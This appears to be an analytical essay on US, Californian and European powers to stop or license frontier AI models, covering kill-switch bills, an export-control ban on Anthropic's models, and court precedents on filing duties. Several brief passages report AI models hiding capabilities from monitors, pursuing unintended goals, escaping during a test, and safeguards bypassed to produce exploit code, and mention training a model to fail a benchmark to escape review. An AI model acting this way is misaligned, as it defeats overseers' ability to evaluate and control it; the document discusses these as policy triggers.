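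The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator with ongoing access to their records. The evaluator would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A developer with worrying results would therefore have good reason to talk to the department before launch, but one with ordinary results would not, because the Secretary could act only against catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

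### The AI Kill Switch Act and California's report

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the same month. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a "covered incident". A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

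An official could not use this power in response to a worrying test result, because an incident must already have occurred outside structured testing. An unintended action by the system counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Hiding a capability from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend, counts even if nobody is hurt.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the breach. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach, in which the models got out during a test.

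California's proposal would allow earlier action. In November 2026 a state agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended letting officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the developer would have to comply at once but could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves.

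The recommendations would also give officials more grounds for acting. Licensed auditors would test models throughout development and send the state unredacted findings, and developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would set the safety standards that companies now write for themselves, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor's office. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature passes them.

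| | Who decides | What they must find | When the order takes effect | How the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Normally after the developer has had ten working days to respond | EU courts, with the measure in force meanwhile |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | When the judge orders it | Ordinary appeal to a higher court |
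| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | On delivery | Hearing at Commerce, then a court once the order is final |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | On issue | Petition to the Secretary, and to an appeals court |
| California's report | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | On issue | Court, including a request for a temporary injunction |

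### Agency orders and court orders

If an agency can order a model offline itself, the model becomes unavailable before the dispute is settled, and the developer loses money if the officials were wrong. If the agency has to ask a judge, the model stays available in the meantime, which leaves the public exposed to any danger the officials correctly identified.

American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. But a judge has to understand the evidence well enough to act on it, and even specialists find tests of frontier models hard to interpret. Officials also have to be willing to sue. Merger law suggests that relying on lawsuits is workable, since companies often settle or abandon a deal once the antitrust agencies are ready to go to court. Those agencies rely on settled law, though, and a developer facing the first lawsuit under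 a new AI statute might prefer to fight.

An agency has the advantage of expertise and speed, but its officials can abuse the power or keep a model offline out of caution. Under the FRONTIER Act, the decision would rest with the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, who must consult the department's senior AI security official but does not need that official's agreement. No court could examine the evidence for the first 45 days.

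A combination seems better than either extreme. An agency order could take effect at once but expire after a week or two unless a judge confirmed it. This would deal with a real emergency and limit the damage from a mistaken or politically motivated order. The provisional remedies in Anthropic's framework would work this way, and California's proposal comes close, although the developer would have to start the court case. The developer is the only party likely to go to court anyway. Neither congressional bill gives a worried researcher or a potential victim a way to appeal if the Secretary decides not to act.

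### Too weak or too strong

Critics who find these powers too weak mostly object to the thresholds. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the draft bill lax and points to a conflict of interest, because AI companies could pay their own evaluators. The draft forbids tying pay to results, but that may not be enough, since Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies to get more work. California's report suggests that the state could assign auditors instead. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes that a company the law would regulate wrote the draft.

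The objection to the numbers is a good one. SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define the risks that developers must assess and describe, and there a high threshold only means that some dangers go unreported. When the threshold is a condition for stopping a model, the government must let a model stay on sale even if it might help someone kill 40 people. Requiring the harm to be imminent makes the condition stricter still, because a safety test can show what a model can do but rarely when somebody will use it. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading companies have recently disclosed caused deaths or damage on this scale. The bill covers future harm, so this does not prove the power would be useless, but it suggests officials could rarely use it.

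Vanguard reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Others think that even a strong power to stop releases would not be enough. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, argues that developers need a general slowdown to test and correct models that are approaching human ability. Emergency orders deal with one model at a time, after someone has noticed the danger, and officials may not get the evidence they need if a model hides its intentions.

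On the other side, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use a kill switch fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and far more likely to use it wrongly. He also fears that companies will treat the official requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. His first point is convincing for an attack that is over in minutes, when only the company's own engineers can react in time. It is weaker if the company refuses to act or the danger builds over weeks. The worry about a false baseline applies more to California's proposed standards than to a stop order, which sets no standard for companies to meet.

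The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss. Even if officials may use the power only against an imminent catastrophe, they initially decide what counts as one. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring written reasons and reports to Congress, and the draft bill does so by requiring a judge's involvement.

None of the American proposals has become law. In September, the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trump has dismissed calls to regulate AI, so Congress may need to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours sees signs that kill switches might win supermajorities in the new Congress. California may move first. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature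 on "real shutdown authority", and state lawmakers can introduce new bills from 7 December.

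## Voluntary review backed by the threat of a ban

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that left developers free to choose whether to show the government their models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a law about exports to force Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of its own new model because officials had asked it to. The White House maintains that developers don't need anyone's permission to release a model, but its critics think that in practice they now do.

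### Testing by agreement

Federal officials were already testing unreleased models, although no law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements that gave NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to their major new models before and after public release. CAISI, part of NIST, runs the tests. The agreements were weaker than a notification law because a developer could stop cooperating without breaking any law. The testers had no power over a launch, even after a bad result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

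### Executive Order 14409

After Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, the White House began work on firmer rules. An early draft of the executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the administration scrapped it in May. On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

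Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, though news reports have often counted from the public launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials access to its model for only a weekend would still comply with the order.

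Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, secured this provision because he feared licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator.

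The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to federal departments, so the Commerce Department could demand a licence under another law without breaching the order. Section 5 also denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not rely on the disclaimer to sue.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, the same split it later used for their 5.1 successors. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, passed the finding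 to the government. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and that Anthropic had not done so.

As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that "until further notice" it needed an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person, in any country. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, which also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours of receiving the letter.

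The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaw narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the ban denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. These results come from the company that wanted the ban lifted, but the government has published no evidence against them.

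The government's explanations also implied different conditions for ending the lockdown. If the problem was the flaw, Anthropic could fix it. But the official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks and was outside Anthropic's control.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, normally through public rules. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective immediately, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the bureau has often used these letters to stop sales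 of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and a public rule often follows. It had never used one as broadly as it did in the Anthropic directive.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter also restricted Canadians and Germans. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

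The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, so the government would have to show that chatting with Fable releases the model to the user.

The Harvard essay calls that a considerable stretch. A user who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export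 rule excludes object code, the compiled program a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal basis was plausible but depended on what the government was controlling. Model weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the flaw. Particular answers from the models might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build an attack tool, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law was insufficient.

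On 18 June four House members sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the public-notice process the Act requires for emerging technologies, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. A month later two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Both bills specify what it would take to lift a restriction and who would decide.

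### The lawsuit and the end of the ban

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing over the letter, but one of its customers sued. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada who had lost access to Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, and it also planned to seek a preliminary order, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, it argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

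A challenger has few other arguments, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to handle licence applications within a reasonable time. Even under a formal licensing requirement, Anthropic could have lacked the protections that normally come with one.

On 26 June, three days after Legion sued, the government began to retreat. Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. Fable had stronger safeguards but stayed restricted, because the government was approving particular users and Fable was for everyone. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and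 new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and customers got Fable back the next day, 19 days after losing it. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic has also promised officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

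Legion dropped its claims within days, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case ended before the court decided whether access to a model is an export, or whether such an order unlawfully restrains speech. The Commerce Department could send the same letter again, and the next recipient would have no precedent to rely on.

### OpenAI's twenty customers

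In late June, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and had expected to stagger the release, but not to limit it this much.

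On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one, which would make the process one of approval. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which would be notification. Approval is the likelier reading because OpenAI reportedly had not foreseen the government approving each customer. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It said it had agreed because this seemed the surest way to get a broad release within weeks.

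CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI said it had received a green light, then released the model to the public on 9 July.

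The White House disputed that phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited section 3(c) of the executive order.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline but did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official replied that the White House did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. On 4 August the administration presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta,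 Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the participants agreed to the framework and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that a country cannot regulate its most important technology by secret, voluntary rules (quoted in Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is a reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and escape review. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the officials who make the decision or what happens when they find a problem. A company outside the scheme also cannot tell whether its model is covered without asking, which reveals the model to officials.

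The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether participants may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of the offer when the June letter arrived.

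### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

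The accord gives developers fewer obligations to the government than the June order does. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors and internal teams report to the company's board. Developers do not have to notify officials of test results or get their approval before release. The signatories conceded that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the White House as moving away from the scrutiny it ordered in June, though nobody has withdrawn the June order.

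The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

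### Is this licensing?

The fullest case that voluntary review backed by the threat of a ban amounts to licensing is Adam Conner's article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. Since no law requires approval, his argument depends on what companies do and why.

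This kind of review relies on the government's ability to take a model off the market. The June letter did this within hours, without a judge or published evidence. Defenders of the administration answer that the ban was short and dealt with a specific flaw that Anthropic had refused to fix. The ban lasted only nineteen days, but Anthropic ended it by accepting commitments about future models, and Lutnick can reimpose it. The flaw was specific, but the company's tests suggest that other models on sale had the same ability to find flaws. The ban's legal basis is weak, but that helps other developers only if they are prepared to spend months in court while a rival sells its model.

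The argument also holds only if other developers believe they could be next. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI has not said so. The administration reportedly had no plans to send similar letters to other companies, and its relationship with Anthropic was unusually bad. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. A rival could have concluded that the letter was meant to punish Anthropic and did not threaten anyone else.

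But the lack of a general rule offers developers little reassurance, because without a published rule to check a model against, they can only guess what might provoke a letter. OpenAI's preview delayed its full launch by 13 days. If OpenAI expected a ban to last 19 days and to cost as much per day as the delay, complying made financial sense only if the chance of a ban was above 68%. If a ban costs three times as much per day, because customers have already built products on the model, the figure falls to 23%. When OpenAI agreed to the preview, Fable had been offline for almost two weeks with no end date, so OpenAI had no reason to assume that a ban would be over in 19 days.

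The White House's main reply is that participation is legally optional, and OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any law. But the system could still amount to de facto licensing, which exists only where the law doesn't require approval. A better test is what happens to a developer that refuses. In the only example, the letter came after Anthropic declined to pause Fable.

Conner is less convincing in treating this as a system that covers the whole frontier. Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, but giving access is different from waiting for consent. The large developers have agreed to the August framework, but its terms are not public, so it is unclear whether they now wait for an answer before they launch. There is no public evidence that smaller labs do. The label fits OpenAI and Anthropic in June and July 2026,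 though it understates Anthropic's case, since the letter imposed an actual licence requirement. It is unclear whether the label fits the industry today, and the administration could answer that by publishing the framework.

Conner's deeper worry is that officials could abuse their power. They could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a new model and refuse the other, or hold back a company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. These are hypothetical examples, and he has no evidence that either has happened, but under a secret process the losing side might never find out. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

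### The five questions and the invented case

The answers differ between the executive order as written, the letter to Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 preview.

| | Executive order | Letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the developer release if the government stays silent? | Yes | Not to foreigners, so in effect to nobody | Legally yes, but OpenAI waited |
| Who must act to prevent a release? | The order lets nobody prevent one | Commerce, by sending a letter | Officials, by asking |
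| Who must prove what? | Nobody has to prove anything | Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce that its safeguards were adequate | OpenAI had to reassure the testers |
| On what grounds can the government refuse? | None, though hacking ability decides which models are covered | Military-intelligence use, on paper | Unspecified security concerns |
| What if the developer releases anyway? | Nothing | Civil and criminal penalties | No legal penalty, but perhaps a letter |

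Whether the order covers a model depends on the NSA's benchmark, which measures hacking. The invented developer's three failures concern biological weapons, so they don't affect whether its model is covered. If it is covered, the developer can hand it over on 1 March and still launch on 15 March, since two weeks is within "up to 30 days". The developer can also decline to take part.

If the developer does take part, an official who has seen the three answers might ask it on 12 March to start with 20 approved customers. The developer may refuse. The official could then turn to the Commerce Department, which would have a more conventional reason to act than it had against Fable. According to Just Security, Congress lets the department send "is informed" letters about activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department would not have to show that the safeguards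 fail more than 5% of the time, or that the three answers would help anyone. It would have to defend treating a chat as an export only if the developer sued.

An agreed severity scale would give both sides a shared basis for argument before that point. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for hacking flaws. It scores a way around the safeguards by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could discover it. If the developer's three answers matched a textbook, they would score low on the first measure, however often the safeguards failed.

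### Foreign takeovers: filing to avoid a forced sale

The US government has long run a voluntary review backed by the threat of a ban. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. Most buyers do not have to notify the committee, but many do anyway, because the president can order a buyer to sell the company years after the purchase. The Chinese company Kunlun began buying the dating app Grindr in 2016 without notifying the committee, and had to sell it in 2020 after the committee objected. Few buyers resist for long. The government first went to court to enforce such an order in February 2026, over a Chinese purchase of a Californian video-communications company, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026).

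A buyer that files gets a review with deadlines and, if the committee clears the deal, protection from later review. The committee has 45 days for a first review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The government generally cannot reopen a cleared deal unless the parties gave false information or broke their commitments.

No published text gives AI developers such an assurance. Government testers helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the Commerce Department restricted the model three days afterwards. Submitting a model may earn a developer goodwill, but the government can still restrict the model a week later. The government would find it hard to promise more, because people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards, whereas the facts about a takeover are mostly known when the committee reviews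 it. It could, however, promise not to act on a weakness that its own testers had seen and accepted.

In 2018 Congress required filing for some deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest, and let the committee require it for deals involving critical technologies. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing, and can be fined up to the value of the deal if they do not. The law does not require them to have clearance before closing, but cautious buyers wait for it anyway, because being ordered to sell a company they have already bought would be expensive.

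## How courts have told notice from permission

Long before frontier AI models existed, governments were presenting permission requirements as filing requirements, and some of the people affected went to court. Judges in France, the European Union and the United States have ruled on duties to file before founding a club, carrying cash abroad, addressing a meeting or showing a film. In each case, the judges had to explain why a filing duty was acceptable or why it went too far.

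### The French receipt

Most French clubs, charities and campaign groups are associations, which people can found under a law of 1901 without asking permission. To give an association legal capacity, so that it can own property or sue, the founders file a declaration with the prefecture, the central government's local office, and get a receipt. In 1970 the Paris police prefect refused a receipt to a group, co-founded by Simone de Beauvoir, that supported a far-left newspaper. A court ruled in January 1971 that he had no power to refuse, so the government asked parliament for a new procedure.

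The bill, printed as the Sénat's *Projet de loi adopté par l'Assemblée nationale* (1971), gave the prefecture five days to issue a receipt. Within that time, a prosecutor could summon the founders before a judge if their association seemed to have an unlawful purpose or to be reviving a dissolved one. The judge had eight days to rule, and if he did not, the founders got their receipt at once. If he ordered a delay, the case had to reach the full court within another eight days. That court then had two months to close the association's premises, ban its meetings or dissolve it. If it did none of these, the prefecture had to issue the receipt even if the prosecutor appealed.

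This was mild compared with most licensing systems. The prefect could not refuse anyone, the prosecutor had to go to a judge, the founders could go ahead if the authorities did not act, and the wait could not last much longer than two and a half months. The Senate rejected the bill, the National Assembly passed it anyway, and the Senate's president referred it to the Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution.

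The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 71-44 DC of 16 July 1971* (1971) struck the procedure down. The Council held that freedom of association was a constitutional principle, and that founders only had to file a declaration before making an association public. An association's validity could not depend on prior intervention by officials or judges, even if its purpose appeared unlawful. The Council allowed an exception for measures on particular categories of association.

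The rest of the law survived, including the duty to issue a receipt within five days and the prosecutor's power to ask a court to dissolve an unlawful association after its creation. In a later commentary, the Conseil constitutionnel wrote that the law's main purpose had been the part struck down, the prior check by judges.

The prior check therefore did not count as a notification, even with deadlines and an independent judge. But the decision protects a constitutional freedom, and it would not prevent France from making companies wait for a receipt before selling a product.

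### Cash at the Spanish border

On 10 November 1992, customs officers at La Junquera, on the Spanish side of the French border, found about 50 million pesetas in banknotes hidden in Aldo Bordessa's car. Spanish law required travellers to declare sums above 1 million pesetas and to get authorisation for sums above 5 million, roughly €30,000. Bordessa had no authorisation, so the police arrested him and confiscated the money. His lawyers could rely on an EU directive that allowed capital to move freely between member states but let governments take the measures needed to prevent breaches of their laws.

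In *Bordessa and Others* (1995), the European Court of Justice accepted that Spain could fight tax evasion, money laundering, drug trafficking and terrorism, and considered whether Spain needed to require authorisation for cash exports or only a declaration. The court rejected authorisation because it suspended every export until officials consented, which left a legal freedom to their discretion and made it "illusory". A declaration let the authorities supervise effectively without suspending exports.

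Spain objected that it could punish offenders only if the law required authorisation. The judges replied that Spain had not shown why it couldn't impose criminal penalties for failing to declare. Likewise, an AI law can impose heavy penalties for failing to report without giving any official a veto, as the US survey power behind the 2023 federal reporting order did.

Ten months later, in *Sanz de Lera and Others* (1995), the European Court of Justice extended the rule to cash bound for countries outside the EU. The case concerned three travellers carrying between about 12 million and 30 million pesetas each towards Switzerland, Britain and Turkey. Instead of asking permission, the judges said, travellers could declare who they were and what the money was for. For notification to be an adequate substitute, officials would have to examine the declarations rapidly, investigate suspicious ones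 in time and punish anyone who broke the law.

Requiring a declaration can also be a restriction. In a 2002 case about land in the Austrian state of Salzburg, buyers had to declare their nationality and whether they would use the land as a main home or for business. The European Court of Justice held that this requirement restricted the free movement of capital, but that the treaties allowed the restriction.

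The judges preferred notification because Spain could achieve its aims with it. That depends on whether officials can still do something useful once they know, so the judgments do not favour notification in every field. The EU's Services Directive of 2006 similarly lets a member state require authorisation for a service only if a milder measure would not work, in particular because an inspection afterwards would come too late. A government that wanted to license AI models could argue that inspection would come too late for published model weights, which nobody can recall, but the argument is much weaker for a chatbot that the company can switch off.

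### A union organiser's card

Registration can restrict people even if officials never turn anyone down. In 1943 Texas began requiring paid union organisers to obtain a card from its Secretary of State before recruiting members. R. J. Thomas, the president of the car workers' union, came to speak to oil workers near Houston that September. About six hours before the meeting he received a court order forbidding him to recruit without a card. He spoke to some 300 people anyway, invited them all to join the union and then invited one man by name. A judge sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine.

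In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), Texas argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that its law was "a registration statute and nothing more", under which officials had no discretion. Five of the nine justices reversed Thomas's sentence, holding that requiring someone to register before making a public speech for a lawful cause was generally incompatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech and assembly. It therefore didn't matter whether the Secretary of State had any discretion.

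The record suggests that he used very little. In the law's first weeks his office issued 223 cards and returned 40 or 50 applications as incomplete. Applicants resubmitted most of these and got their cards, and the office had not denied anyone outright. The majority still noted that the officials had to judge whether an applicant was acting in good faith, and that the time needed to comply could become a restraint, but it left both points undecided.

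New York's disclosure statement for large AI developers works much like the Texas card. If deploying a model counted as making a speech, even this modest filing requirement would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. But the majority also wrote that a state could impose reasonable registration on someone who went beyond speech and collected money or signed up subscribers. A company with $500 million in revenue does collect money.

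Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result, distinguished practising an occupation from speaking about it. In his view, a state may stop someone practising medicine without a licence, but it may not stop an unlicensed person from urging people to follow a school of medical thought. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, thought Thomas was practising an occupation, and saw the card as the ordinary identification that states ask of lawyers, nurses and insurance agents.

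### The Maryland film board

Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered an explicit licensing system in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland prohibited anyone from showing a film unless a board of censors approved it as "moral and proper". Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to the board, and a court convicted him even though the state conceded that it would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It ruled that a person who could have obtained a licence by applying may still challenge a licensing scheme for speech, because officials could use the scheme to suppress other people's speech.

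The Court had ruled in 1961 that a city could require exhibitors to submit films in advance. In *Freedman* it set out the safeguards that such a system needs:

1. The censor must prove that the film falls outside the protection of free speech.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Until the court decides, any restraint may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest workable time.
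3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland failed on all three. Its board had no deadline, a rejected exhibitor had to sue, and the film stayed off the screen in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the exhibitor waited four months for the first judgment and six months in all for the final victory. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, but few exhibitors would get that far, so without a quick route to court the board's decision was usually final. A cinema owner rarely has enough money at stake in one film to pay for a lawsuit, and a distributor can show the film in another state.

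In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to Chicago's film ordinance and struck it down too, because local court rules guaranteed a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer but not a prompt decision. Maryland kept its board but rewrote the law. According to a later Supreme Court dissent, the new law required the board to carry the burden of proof at every stage and a court to rule promptly. The dissenting justice objected that any censorship was unconstitutional, however speedy.

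An AI law with these safeguards would give the hypothetical developer a good chance of being allowed to release its model. If it submitted the model on 1 March, the agency might have until 8 March to approve it or sue. Since 3 failures in 100 attempts would not prove a breach of a 5% limit, the agency would need better evidence within days. These rules would be close to what Anthropic's draft bill would require for the gravest risks, and very different from the FRONTIER Act's 45-day suspension without a judge's involvement.

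### Suspension, discretion, burden and speed

The judges kept returning to the same features of a filing duty. They wanted to know whether the activity had to wait, how much choice officials had, who had to prove the case and how soon a court would rule. They did not weigh them alike. The French Council objected to any wait imposed by a prior check, even under a judge with a deadline. The European judges objected to suspension and discretion together, and the American ones tolerated a short suspension of films if the other safeguards were strong. Applied to four procedures for AI models and mergers, the questions give these answers:

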